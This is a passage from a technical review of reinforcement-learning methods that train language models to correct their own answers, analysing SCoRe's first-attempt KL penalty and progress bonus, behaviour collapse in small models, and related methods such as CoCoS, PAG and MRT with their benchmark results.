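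Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, found that a model can repeat a wrong answer even when it did not produce that answer itself. They planted wrong answers in the conversation as if the model had given them earlier, then asked the question again. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, they chose the wrong answers at random. After two planted answers, between 45% and 87% of the mistakes of seven open-weight models matched the planted answer, and after ten, between 75% and 99% did. A model that picked among the three wrong options at random would match it a third of the time. Planted mistakes also lowered the accuracy of three large commercial models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on spatial reasoning by an average of 37%.

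The planted answers also narrowed the models' output without any training. After two planted answers, the entropy of Qwen2.5-7B's choices fell from 0.58 bits to 0.09. By the collision bound, two samples agree at least 67% of the time at 0.58 bits and at least 94% of the time at 0.09 bits. The conversation can therefore narrow a model's output distribution, as reinforcement learning can.

If the model already tends to copy what it sees, and copying earns more reward than revising, two-attempt training only has to strengthen that tendency. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers does not reliably remove it. With three planted mistakes in the conversation, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 40.2% on three reasoning tests before such training and 39.5% after it, while Gemma 2 2B improved from 22.2% to 28.8%. When Nam and colleagues also planted wrong answers during training, Qwen scored 42.8% and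 Gemma 46.4%. The models had learned to disregard planted mistakes, but this did not consistently make them better at correcting a series of their own answers. Ignoring a bad answer restores the accuracy the model would have had without it, but does not help the model solve problems it could not already solve.

### Successful corrections may be too rare to learn from

Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, offer the simpler explanation that training cannot reinforce what the model almost never does. Their setting differs slightly from the two-attempt one, because they study models that answer questions about images and correct themselves within a single response, after a special marker. When they appended "Wait" to the reasoning of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, 0.3% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 0.2% from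 right to wrong. With "Alternatively", none changed from wrong to right and 0.3% changed from right to wrong. Even during reinforcement learning with a prompt that encouraged self-correction, fewer than 1% of responses went from wrong to right.

They then trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its accuracy before and after the marker was nearly identical throughout training. Unlike Gemini, this model had no habit of revising to lose. It had learned the format of a correction from supervised examples but never learned to use it well.

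In the "Wait" test, about 265 responses stayed right for every one that went from wrong to right. Since both earn the same reward, training on such a mixture mostly reinforces keeping the first answer.

Ding and colleagues create the missing episodes by recombining the model's own responses. The model writes eight responses to a problem, each with one part before the marker and one after it. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 64 combinations. The method adds eight of these to the original eight responses, chosen to balance right and wrong endings and to favor wrong answers followed by right ones. The full method averaged 71.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 68.6% when the added combinations were chosen at random and 67.4% without them. The choice of episodes therefore mattered more than their number. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of rare corrections,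 because the selection also balanced right and wrong endings.

The rarity of fixes is a poor explanation of how Gemini's collapse began. At the untrained model's rates, a batch of 512 episodes would contain about 24 fixes, which is a reasonable number of examples, though it would also contain about 81 breaks. The untrained model kept eight right answers for every fix, compared with 265 in Ding and colleagues' test. But rarity may well explain why the collapse lasts. If the model changes its answers so seldom that only 0.3% of episodes contain a fix, a batch of the same size will have one or two. Kumar and colleagues similarly write that the close coupling of the two attempts leaves the model with too little variety to learn from in later rounds.

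### When repeating an answer is the right policy

Collapse sounds like a malfunction, but often a model can do no better than repeat itself. Let c be the probability that the first answer is right, given everything the model can tell about it, and let s be the chance that a different answer is right if the first is wrong. Keeping the answer succeeds with probability c and replacing it with probability (1 − c)s, so the model should keep it whenever

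c > s / (1 + s)

If s is 20%, the threshold is about 17%. A model should then keep an answer with only a 20% chance of being right, because a replacement would be right only 16% of the time. Even a model that correctly suspects a mistake may not have a better answer.

Now suppose the model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Then c is the same for every problem and equals the model's first-attempt accuracy. If c is above 50%, replacing answers makes the final answers less accurate, whatever the value of s. Solving the problem again from scratch does not help either, since the new attempt is on average only as accurate as the first. At the 28.7% accuracy of untrained Llama 3 8B, replacing answers would raise accuracy only if more than 40% of the replacements for wrong answers were right. Repeating the first answer is therefore usually the best policy that training can reach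 when a model cannot detect its mistakes.

Small models may be close to this condition. When Jiang and colleagues asked untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B to judge its own answers to MATH problems, it identified only 4.4% of the wrong answers as wrong and confirmed only 52.9% of the right ones. The low second figure suggests that some of its replies may not have contained a usable verdict.

Once the model has been told that its answer was wrong, c is zero, and any alternative with some chance of success is better than repetition. If the right answer had a probability of 20% and the rejected one 50%, ruling out the rejected answer raises the right answer's probability to 40%. Liu and colleagues' model had been told that its answers had failed, so its five identical attempts were plain errors. Repetition is common even after such feedback. After a message that its answer was incorrect, Qwen3-8B gave the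 same wrong answer to MATH problems 60.9% of the time.

Reinforcement learning can reduce repetition when the model can see that its first attempt failed. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a model on 191 interactions that contained a failed call to an external tool. The model chose the next action in each, and it corrected 27.2% of the failed calls before reinforcement learning and 41.4% after. In one case, the trained model removed an argument that the tool did not support; repeating the call would have produced the same error. The risk of repetition is greatest when many first answers are right and the model has to identify the wrong ones itself.

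### Which causes can act together, and what would remove them

These explanations are compatible, and in Gemini's case they fit into a plausible sequence. The initial losses from revising discourage changes, and a tendency to copy makes repeating the first answer easy to learn. As the model changes fewer answers, it also makes fewer corrections that training could reinforce. Once first attempts are mostly right on the training problems, revising can add little reward. Qwen2.5-1.5B probably entered the same sequence with a much smaller initial loss from revising and a stronger tendency to copy.

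These explanations lead to different remedies. If the main problem is equal rewards, training should either temporarily keep the first attempt from improving or give extra reward for corrections. SCoRe does both. If the main problem is that changes lower the reward on average, a bonus for corrections will help only as far as it teaches the model to recognize its mistakes, and training that ability separately would be more direct. If the main problem is that corrections are rare, the model needs more examples of them, such as Ding and colleagues' recombined responses.

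One remedy for a narrow range of answers is to reward variety or penalize repetition. This makes sense when the model can detect that its first answer was wrong. Otherwise, it risks bringing back the original problem, since untrained Gemini changed its answers often and was usually wrong when it did. Hiding the first attempt is the surest way to remove the influence of the visible answer, but the model would then be solving the problem afresh rather than correcting an answer.

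## Keeping the first attempt close to the original model

Kumar and colleagues split SCoRe's training into two stages. In Stage I, they reward only the second attempt and use a strong KL penalty to keep the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. In Stage II, they drop that extra penalty, reward both attempts and add the progress bonus. The Stage I penalty limits improvement in the first attempt, which developers normally want, so that the model does not settle on repeating its first answer before it has learned to revise.

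### The Stage I objective

Stage I looks for the parameters θ that maximize the average, over training problems and sampled answers, of

r2 − β2 · KL(πθ(· | x) ‖ πref(· | x))

Here r2 is the second attempt's reward, πθ(· | x) is the distribution from which the model in training draws its first attempt at problem x, and πref(· | x) is the original model's distribution for the same problem. The KL divergence between them is zero when the two distributions are identical, and the coefficient β2 sets how heavily divergence is penalized. The first attempt's reward, r1, does not appear in the formula. The general KL penalty, with its coefficient of 0.01, still applies, but Kumar and colleagues omit it from the formula for clarity.

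Kumar and colleagues set β2 to 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for programming, which is 10 and 25 times the general coefficient. If a first attempt becomes a thousand times as probable as it was under the original model, the penalty reduces the reward by 0.69 in mathematics and 1.73 in programming, compared with 0.07 from the general penalty alone. The reduction in programming is larger than the reward for a correct second attempt. In a solution of 300 tokens, the word fragments that models write one at a time, raising the probability of each token by only 2.3% makes the whole solution a thousand times as probable. They add that β2 can also vary during training to keep the penalty and the second attempt's objective at a similar size.

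The penalty is meant to keep training on second attempts from also changing first attempts. SCoRe trains each attempt only on its own reward, and the first attempt has none in Stage I. But in the ordinary two-attempt run, rewarding only second attempts improved first attempts too.

### What the model gains from a first attempt that stays the same

Kumar and colleagues concede that keeping the first attempt close to the original model looks like a poor choice, since a first attempt with fewer mistakes should lead to a better second one. They do it because the original model's two attempts are too closely coupled, and training both at once strengthens that coupling.

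If first-attempt accuracy cannot rise, second-attempt accuracy can improve only if the model corrects more wrong answers or spoils fewer right ones. The model can no longer reach full reward by learning to answer correctly at once and then repeat the answer. For untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash, repeating the first answer would still increase reward at the beginning, but only until second-attempt accuracy on MATH reached the first attempt's 52.6%. Anything else the model learns about solving problems can increase its reward only if the second answer differs from the first.

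The constraint also leaves the model many mistakes to practice correcting. At a first-attempt accuracy of 52.6%, a batch of 512 episodes contains about 243 wrong first attempts. If training had raised accuracy on the training problems to 95%, the batch would contain about 26, all from the hardest problems. Under the constraint, Stage I mistakes remain ordinary ones of the kind the model made from the start. By the time Stage II begins to reward first attempts as well, the model should already produce a range of second answers that differ from the first, some of them right. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen the successful ones.

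The best evidence for the penalty comes from comparing Stage I with the ordinary run. Both reward only the second attempt, so the main difference is β2. In the ordinary run, the model soon stopped changing its answers, but with Stage I it kept proposing different answers, even during Stage II. Omitting Stage I from SCoRe reduced the final net gain on MATH from 4.4 to 2.2 points, but that comparison removes the whole stage, so it cannot isolate the penalty's effect.

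### Stored first attempts

In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues sampled the original model repeatedly on the training problems and stored its solutions. They used these solutions, alongside the model's current first attempts, as starting points for second attempts. They found this most useful in Stage II, when the model's own first attempts may have moved away from the original model's, and when training problems were scarce. They describe the benefit as substantial but give no figures for it.

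Pair-SFT also used stored first attempts, and it made the model worse at correcting its own mistakes. Unlike Pair-SFT, SCoRe has the current model write every second attempt, so training can penalize bad revisions as well as reward good ones. SCoRe also uses fresh first attempts alongside the stored ones, so the model keeps training to correct its current mistakes.

*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* tests a comparison method called Turn-RL, which uses reinforcement learning to train only second attempts and takes the first attempts from a fixed set of stored samples. The results vary widely by model. On MBPP, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B went from 36.4% accuracy on the first attempt to 55.4% on the second, fixing wrong answers on 19.8% of problems and breaking correct ones on 0.8%. Llama 3.2 1B went from 16.6% to 16.4%.

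The models' own first attempts also changed a lot, although Turn-RL didn't train them directly. DeepSeek-Coder's first-attempt accuracy more than doubled from 16.6%. On ODEX, a set of Python tasks not used in training, Qwen2.5-1.5B's first-attempt accuracy fell from 21.2% to 10.9%. Storing first attempts fixes what the model practices on, but limiting how the model itself answers the first time requires something like SCoRe's penalty.

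### The price of a separate stage

Kumar and colleagues list the need for more than one training run as a limitation and suggest merging the two stages. Developers must also choose another coefficient, whose published values differ by a factor of 2.5 between mathematics and programming. Kumar and colleagues tried to give every training method the same number of samples and updates, so the benefit of the extra stage did not come simply from more computation. But Stage I uses part of that fixed budget, and first attempts cannot improve during it. On HumanEval, SCoRe's first-attempt accuracy after both stages was 52.4%, compared with 53.7% for the original model. The difference is only two problems, but training had not improved first attempts, and the whole benefit came from the second attempt.

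### Collapse in small models

*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, which introduces the CoCoS training method, reports that Stage I failed completely on Qwen2.5-1.5B. During training, the first-attempt penalty grew out of control and the reward for second attempts fell to zero. This is worse than behavior collapse, in which the model at least keeps the accuracy of its first answers.

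They trace the failure to copying. When untrained Qwen's second attempt was wrong, it had nearly always left the program almost unchanged (an edit distance ratio of at most 0.05), unlike Gemini. When simply asked to revise, Qwen fixed only 1.4% of the MBPP problems and broke 0.6%. If a second program earns a reward, the update makes that program more probable as a second attempt. Because the first attempt is nearly the same text and comes from the same parameters, the update is likely to make it more probable too. The penalty for departing from the original model then pushes the first attempt's probability back down. Since the texts overlap so much, this also makes the second attempt less probable, which counteracts the reward.

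This account explains why the model would fail to learn, but it explains the fall to zero less well. A model that cannot change should keep its original accuracy. If it has drifted, the penalty should pull it back towards the original model, which could solve some of the problems. At β2 = 0.25, a KL divergence of 4 already makes the penalty as large as the reward for a right answer, so a growing penalty would soon dominate the updates. The penalty kept growing, which suggests that the updates had become unstable, perhaps because the steps were too large or the estimate of the penalty was too noisy.

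The penalty in the CoCoS paper's formula also differs from SCoRe's. It compares the trained model's probability for its own first answer with the original model's probability for a separate reference answer, whereas a KL divergence compares two models' probabilities for the same answer. This may be only loose notation, but if the training code did the same, the experiment is weak evidence about the penalty that Kumar and colleagues used.

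To test their explanation, the CoCoS researchers first fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to give two different answers. They combined Qwen's first attempts with second attempts written by Gemini and deliberately overfitted the copy to MBPP. This copy did not collapse when they trained it with β2 = 0.25. The original Qwen also did not show the instability when they set β2 to zero.

These results show that a strong penalty does not always ruin the training of a model this small, and that the collapse depends on how the model behaves at the start of training. They do not show that the similarity of its two answers was the deciding factor. Fine-tuning on Gemini's programs probably also made second attempts correct more often, particularly on the problems the model had overfitted, and more frequent rewards give a model more to learn from. One could separate the two explanations by fine-tuning a model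 to give second answers that differ from its first but are no more accurate than before. If it still collapsed, scarce rewards would be the more likely cause.

Scarce rewards may help explain why Llama 3.2 1B collapsed. Among its wrong second attempts, 99% contained no edit, and with the penalty its reward quickly fell to zero. Without the penalty, the model took longer to collapse but eventually did. The CoCoS paper suggests that a reward of 0 or 1 gives such a weak model too little information, since a program that passes two of three tests earns no more than one that passes none. The penalty may therefore have sped up a collapse that would have happened without it. CoCoS drops the strong first-attempt penalty and gives partial credit for each test passed.

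### Mixed results with other models

Jiang and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B with their own implementation of SCoRe, and the model did not collapse. They used mathematics problems instead of programs and PPO instead of REINFORCE, which they had found unstable in their setup. Their results allow a comparison between SCoRe and ordinary two-attempt training on three models. The last row averages four mathematics tests, including MATH.

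| Model and test | Ordinary training, first → second attempt | SCoRe, first → second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 62.1% → 64.0% | 61.9% → 63.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 33.3% → 35.4% | 32.0% → 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, four tests | 35.8% → 36.9% | 34.8% → 37.4% |

SCoRe has the larger net gain in every row, but mostly because its first attempts are less accurate. For Llama, its net gain is 3.2 points, compared with 2.1 for ordinary training, but its second attempts are slightly less accurate. SCoRe improves second-attempt accuracy only for Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.5 points. On the 1.5B model, SCoRe slowed the fall in the answer change ratio, but the net gain was almost the same, so the additional changes must have fixed about as many answers as they broke. Jiang and colleagues conclude that training in several stages may be unnecessary.

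It is unclear how much this comparison reflects the first-attempt penalty. Jiang and colleagues describe SCoRe as constraining the first attempt, but they also report using no KL regularization during reinforcement learning and list a KL coefficient of zero. If that setting applied to their version of SCoRe, its first stage rewarded second attempts without keeping first attempts close to the original model's. The result would then not show that small models can tolerate the penalty, or fairly test whether larger ones benefit from it.

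### Later versions of the constraint

*A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss* (2025) reproduces both of SCoRe's stages, including the strict first-attempt penalty, as a baseline for models that work with images and text. Ding and colleagues use a similar stage in their own method. Their model writes both answers in one response, so a single reward for a successful correction would normally also make the wrong first answer more likely. In the first stage, they exclude the first answer from the reward update and add a KL penalty to keep it near the reference model. The difference in accuracy between the two answers grew steadily during this stage. In the second stage, they remove the penalty and apply the reward to the first answer only in responses where this would not conflict with learning to correct.

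Before any reinforcement learning, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned their 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples. The model had written the first answer in each example, and a larger model that could see the correct solution had written the second. The CoCoS researchers did something similar to keep Qwen from collapsing. When Ding and colleagues used the smaller model's own responses for both answers, its output became much less varied and later training went less well. Their success is consistent with the idea that the constraint works only if the model's second answers already differ from its first, though their model was also several times larger than Qwen2.5-1.5B.

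Other methods do not reward the first attempt, and they do this without SCoRe's penalty. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025), a model that fails a task writes a reflection on what went wrong and then tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, only the reflection tokens receive credit. This is meant to teach reflection in general rather than the answers to particular tasks. *MM-ReCoder* begins by training only revisions of a shared first output, but its first outputs still changed.

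*ScRPO* (2025) makes the first attempt part of the prompt. It collects the model's wrong solutions in an error pool and later presents each one with its problem, a statement that the solution failed and a request to reflect and do better. The reward then trains only the correction. Mu and colleagues go further and take whole episodes from the fixed original model, which also avoids generating new ones at every update. Like *ScRPO* and *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, their method can replace Stage I only where an external check can detect failures.

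*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) reverses SCoRe's order. It addresses the same problem, that training every part of a correction at once mixes up the learning signals, but its first stage improves the initial answer and the model's judgment of whether that answer is right. The model learns to revise afterwards, when its judgment is more reliable. It then has fewer wrong first answers to practice on, which SCoRe's Stage I was meant to prevent, but it is better at recognizing which answers need changing. SCoRe's Stage I rewards that ability only indirectly, through the accuracy of the second attempt.

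## The progress bonus and what it changes in training

In Stage II, Kumar and colleagues reward both attempts and add the progress bonus, α(r2 − r1), to the second attempt's reward. They intend the bonus to keep the model from simply answering correctly at once and repeating itself. They recommend a value of α above 1. With the published value of 10, the second attempt earns the following rewards:

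| First attempt | Second attempt | r2 | Bonus | Second attempt's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right (a fix) | 1 | +10 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong (a break) | 0 | −10 | −10 |

SCoRe trains each attempt only on its own reward (turn-level credit), so the bonus is not added to the first attempt's reward, which remains r1. A wrong first answer therefore cannot increase that attempt's reward, whereas it can when both attempts share one total reward.

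### The average effect of the bonus

When the model begins its second attempt, the first is already written and r1 can no longer change. After a wrong first answer, a right second answer is worth 11 and a wrong one 0. After a right first answer, the values are 1 and −10. In both cases a right second answer is worth 11 more than a wrong one, whereas without the bonus it would be worth 1 more. The table doesn't show that training prefers a fix to a repeated right answer by eleven to one, because the model never chooses between those two outcomes.

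The same point can be made in general terms. Kumar and colleagues do not give the following derivation, which is this report's own. The second attempt's reward is

r2 + α(r2 − r1) = (1 + α)r2 − αr1

REINFORCE multiplies this reward by the gradient of log πθ(y2 | x, y1, p). For a given problem and first attempt, the average contribution of the last term, over all possible second attempts, is

−αr1 · Σ πθ(y2 | x, y1, p) ∇θ log πθ(y2 | x, y1, p) = −αr1 · ∇θ Σ πθ(y2 | x, y1, p) = 0

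The last step holds because the probabilities sum to 1 for any parameters. The term −αr1 is therefore a baseline, like b in the basic REINFORCE formula. Sharing parameters between the two attempts doesn't change this, because the term's contribution to the gradient averages to zero separately for every first attempt. This leaves the second attempt's ordinary gradient, multiplied by 1 + α.

On average, then, the bonus only changes how much the second attempt counts relative to everything else. Let g1 and g2 be the expected gradients of the two attempts' plain rewards and k the gradient of the KL penalty before multiplication by its coefficient of 0.01. With α = 10, the expected update follows

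g1 + 11g2 − 0.01k = 11(g2 + 0.09g1 − 0.0009k)

The common factor of 11 matters little because SCoRe uses Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Adding the bonus to Stage II should therefore have much the same effect as setting the weight w on the first attempt's reward to 0.09 and the KL coefficient to 0.0009. This makes Stage II more like Stage I, where the first attempt's reward has no weight.

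The derivation also shows that the bonus can do only so much about collapse. The bonus strengthens the preservation of right answers exactly as much as the correction of wrong ones. Once a model answers every training problem correctly and repeats its answer on the second attempt, g2 is zero, so multiplying it by 11 has no effect. Kumar and colleagues hoped the bonus would steer training away from this solution. If it does, it must do so earlier, by making the model learn more from its second attempts while many first attempts are still wrong.

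With turn-level credit, a bonus for improvement without a matching penalty would make correcting a wrong answer count for more than keeping a right one. The reward formula in *MM-ReCoder* includes an optional bonus η when the second output scores higher than the first, and subtracts nothing when it scores lower. If rewards are 0 and 1, the gap in reward between a right and a wrong second answer would be 1 + η after a wrong first answer and 1 after a right one. However, *MM-ReCoder* applies its bonus to whole episodes, so its results do not test this case.

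### Noise in individual batches

Each training step uses a limited number of sampled episodes, so a term that averages to zero can still make the steps more or less erratic. Suppose that episodes turn out as they did for the finished SCoRe model on the MATH test, with 5.8% fixes and 1.4% breaks, and that b is the average reward of all second attempts. The table compares the REINFORCE weights under the progress bonus with those from multiplying r2 by 11, which has the same expected gradient.

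| Outcome | Share of episodes | Weight with the bonus | Weight with 11 × r2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | 5.8% | +9.9 | +3.9 |
| Right both times | 58.6% | −0.1 | +3.9 |
| Wrong both times | 34.2% | −1.1 | −7.1 |
| Break | 1.4% | −11.1 | −7.1 |

With the bonus, answers that were right both times have almost no influence on the update. Fixes make up half of the total absolute weight, compared with less than 5% without it. The average squared weight, a rough measure of noise, is 7.8 instead of 27.7. Kumar and colleagues describe the bonus as emphasizing episodes in which the answer's correctness changes, which is accurate within a single batch. The exact figures depend on the baseline and on how often each outcome occurs in training.

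The closest published analysis agrees about the average and is more pessimistic about the noise. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, train a model to answer well the first time by learning from second attempts that it wrote after receiving criticism. They consider weighting each second attempt by r2 − r1 and note that subtracting r1 introduces no bias, because r1 does not depend on the second attempt. But they expect this to be noisier than subtracting the average first-attempt reward for the same problem. With N samples per problem, it is noisier when

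Cov(r1, r2) ≤ ½(1 − 1/N) · Var(r1)

The covariance on the left measures how closely the success of the second attempt follows that of the first. In their setting it is low, since criticism helps most when the first attempt has failed. A model that corrects itself without feedback mostly repeats its answers, so its two rewards are usually the same. Suppose it gets a problem right half the time, and its second attempt has the same result as the first nine times out of ten. The covariance is then 0.20, well above the limit, which is at most 0.125, so subtracting r1 reduces the noise.

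Song and colleagues also object that r2 − r1 is zero when both attempts are right, so the model learns nothing from the second answer. This is a drawback when the aim is to transfer good second answers to the first attempt, but it matters less in SCoRe, which trains the first attempt on its own reward.

Experiments with tool-using agents suggest that such baselines can matter a good deal in practice. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, work with tasks that a program can check in parts. If a user wants one alarm moved and two others switched off, for example, there is a check for each alarm. After every turn t, they record the share of checks passed, Φt. Part of the turn's credit is then

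R + c(ΦT − Φt−1)

where R is 1 if the whole task succeeds and 0 otherwise, ΦT is the share passed at the end, and c is 0.5. Since Φt−1 is settled before the turn begins, the argument about r1 applies to it too. On average, this credit points training in the same direction as giving every turn R + cΦT, the final result plus the final progress.

In practice, crediting each turn for its own progress worked better than rewarding final progress. On AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve several applications, Qwen3.5-4B completed 66.3% of the normal test tasks after training on final success alone, 65.4% when the reward also included final progress, and 71.5% with turn-by-turn credit. Turn-by-turn credit also beat final progress for the 9B and 35B models. Ma and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from crediting progress to the turn in which it happens. Lower noise is a likely reason, but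 their method also scales part of the credit differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise.

### When normalization cancels the bonus

Many newer algorithms normalize their rewards. GRPO, for instance, subtracts the average reward of a group from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group consists of eight second attempts at the same problem, all following the same wrong first attempt, and two of them are right. Without the bonus, the right ones have a normalized weight of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The bonus changes the rewards from 1 and 0 to 11 and 0, but the weights stay the same. If the first attempt was right, the rewards with the bonus are 1 and −10, and the weights are still the same.

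*MM-ReCoder* uses groups of this kind in its first stage of reinforcement learning, so SCoRe's bonus would have no effect there. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), an analysis of training that uses a model's majority answer as the reward, makes the general point that when a group contains only two reward values, the size of the gap between them has no effect. A bonus then matters only if it changes which value is higher.

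When first attempts differ within a group, −αr1 does not cancel, so it can still affect the noise. Dividing by the standard deviation removes much of the extra weight on second attempts, but they keep their larger share if first and second attempts are normalized together.

*RRC* (2026), which turns a language model's rankings of answers into rewards, varied a reward scaling factor under GRPO-style normalization. Its results hardly changed between 0.05 and 0.5 but gradually got worse above 1. Normalization would cancel a factor of any size that multiplied the entire reward, so the decline must have another source. *RRC* suggests amplified noise. Kumar and colleagues describe no normalization in SCoRe, so its factor of 11 presumably had its full effect.

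### What SCoRe's ablations show

An ablation removes one part of a method and repeats the training. Kumar and colleagues ran their ablations on MATH and tested each resulting model on the same 500 problems.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Net gain | Net gain in problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 | +22 |
| Without the progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 | +13 |
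| Without Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 | +11 |
| First attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 | −12 |
| STaR instead of REINFORCE in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 | +11 |

Removing the bonus left first-attempt accuracy unchanged, but the model got nine fewer problems right at the second attempt. Removing Stage I reduced the second-attempt total by fifteen. Neither difference is large for a test of this size. The probability of getting such differences by chance depends on how many problems only one of the two models being compared solved, which Kumar and colleagues do not report. If there were 51 such problems, two equally good models would differ by at least nine about one time in four, and by at least fifteen about one time in twenty. The difference of 25 between full SCoRe and training on first attempts only is much harder to attribute to chance.

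That calculation accounts only for the choice of test problems. Two training runs with identical settings can also produce different models because they sample different answers during training. Kumar and colleagues report a single result for each version, with no repeated runs or error bars. Ma and colleagues trained each of their models three times, and the standard deviations of their task completion rates ranged from about 0.5 to 7.4 percentage points. Their tasks are very different from MATH problems, so these figures can't be applied to SCoRe, but run-to-run variation near the middle of that range would be larger than the 1.8 points the bonus appears to add.

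The ablations also do not separate fixes from breaks, so the bonus may have taught the model to correct more mistakes, to spoil fewer right answers, or both. Kumar and colleagues did not try multiplying r2 by 11 without subtracting anything. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from the greater weight on second attempts, but if it worked worse, reduced noise would be the better explanation.

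The model trained only on first attempts is the most useful comparison for anyone deciding whether to use SCoRe. It had the best first attempts in the table, at 61.8%, and a user could accept that answer without asking for a second. SCoRe's second attempts were 2.6 points better, or 13 problems, but SCoRe has to write two answers instead of one.

### A smaller bonus with credit for later rewards

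Kumar and colleagues also tried counting the second attempt's reward toward the first, with the discount d on the later reward set to 0.8 and α set to 1. The model stopped changing its answers, just as in ordinary two-attempt training.

The rewards explain why this might happen. The first attempt's credit was now

r1 + 0.8[r2 + (r2 − r1)] = 0.2r1 + 1.6r2

Two right answers receive a reward of 1.8, and a wrong answer corrected on the second attempt receives 1.6. A right answer changed to a wrong one receives 0.2, and two wrong answers receive 0. The reward is still highest when both attempts are right, which a model can achieve by repeating a correct first answer.

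Kumar and colleagues changed the discount and the bonus together in this run, so it does not show that a bonus with α = 1 is always too small. They also present the run as a variant of ordinary two-attempt training rather than of the full method, and they do not report results for other values of α with turn-level credit.

### The same bonus in another method

Jiang and colleagues also tested SCoRe's bonus in PAG, their method in which the model revises an answer only after detecting an error. They used α = 1 and added turn-level credit. With this α, correcting a wrong first answer earns 2 and spoiling a right one earns −1, so the reward gap between a right and a wrong second answer doubles, rather than growing elevenfold as in SCoRe.

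Both versions used PPO with normalized training weights. The standard version normalized the weights for the model's answers and for its judgments of those answers together, while the other normalized the two groups separately. The results are for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 500 MATH problems.

| Progress bonus | Separate normalization | First attempt | Final answer | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 62.0% | 64.7% | +2.7 |
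| Yes | No | 61.5% | 64.4% | +2.9 |
| No | Yes | 61.8% | 64.7% | +2.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 62.2% | 65.2% | +3.0 |

Used alone, the bonus slightly lowered final accuracy. With separate normalization, it raised final accuracy by 0.5 points, equivalent to two or three problems. First-attempt accuracy rose by 0.4 points, although the bonus does not train first attempts directly, so the net gain between attempts grew by only 0.1 points. Jiang and colleagues averaged 32 answers per problem, so the test results are fairly precise, but they also report only one training run per version. These differences are too small to show that the bonus improved revision.

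Jiang and colleagues think that joint normalization weakened the bonus because it mixed in the weights of the model's judgments. The bonus could also weaken all other training under joint normalization, because it makes the rewards of second attempts vary more. This would include the training of the judgments that decide whether a second attempt takes place, which separate normalization would protect.

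The bonus would probably help less here than in SCoRe for other reasons too. PPO already subtracts its second network's estimate of the reward. If that network can predict whether the first answer was right, it provides most of the noise reduction that −αr1 would bring. If it cannot, the bonus makes the reward harder to predict. Jiang and colleagues also used no KL penalty, so the bonus could not reduce the penalty's relative strength.

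They also tried α = 5 and α = 10 and saw no improvement. Their version of SCoRe, which barely differed from ordinary two-attempt training in the results described earlier, used α = 1 as well, so it did not exactly match the published method. But nothing in their trials suggests that a larger bonus would have changed the outcome.

### Rewarding progress within a long reasoning trace

Reasoning models usually write a long trace before answering, and the trace may contain several approaches, checks and reversals. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea of a progress bonus to these traces.

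They first split traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B into segments at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", then cut the traces short at various points and had the model answer immediately. In traces with 6 to 10 segments, accuracy rose as the model continued. In traces with 41 to 45, further segments often did not improve the answer and sometimes made it worse. Stopping earlier and taking a majority vote over several answers worked better. Training that rewards only the final answer does not discourage such wasted segments, because every part of a successful trace receives the same credit.

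Their method, meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), adds a reward for what each segment contributes. Let J(c) be the probability that the model would answer correctly if it stopped thinking after the text c. The progress made by the next segment z is

J(c, z) − J(c)

If stopping before the segment would give a right answer 30% of the time and stopping after it 50%, the segment's progress is 0.2. MRT multiplies this progress by a constant α and adds the result to the usual reward for the final answer. A segment can earn this bonus without containing an answer, for example by ruling out a bad approach. Qu and colleagues contrast this with SCoRe, which in their view leaves too little room for exploration because it rewards every attempt for its own result.

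In MRT's bonus, J(c) is fixed before the model writes the segment, so it acts as a baseline and drops out on average, just as r1 does in SCoRe's. That leaves SCoRe's bonus with r2, which was already in the objective, and MRT's with J(c, z), the model's chance of answering correctly if it stopped after that segment. The final reward contains J(c, z) only for the last segment. MRT's bonus can therefore change which traces training favors, while SCoRe's bonus, on average, changes only the second attempt's weight.

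This depends on crediting each segment separately. If a whole trace received the sum of its segments' progress, the intermediate values would cancel, leaving only the difference between the final and initial values.

In the reinforcement learning version, the model writes part of a trace and stops after a random number of segments. It then produces several continuations, along with extra samples in which it must answer at once. Comparing the two shows whether further thinking improves on what the model could already do. For simplicity, Qu and colleagues apply the bonus once, at the end of the trace. They expect this to be equivalent in theory to crediting each segment separately, but to make the updates considerably noisier, so their results do not show directly how well separate credit would work.

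They compared MRT with GRPO rewarded only for the final answer. The figures are averages over five mathematics tests, with 20 answers per problem.

| Starting model | Before training | Final-answer reward only | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9% | 46.0% | 47.1% |

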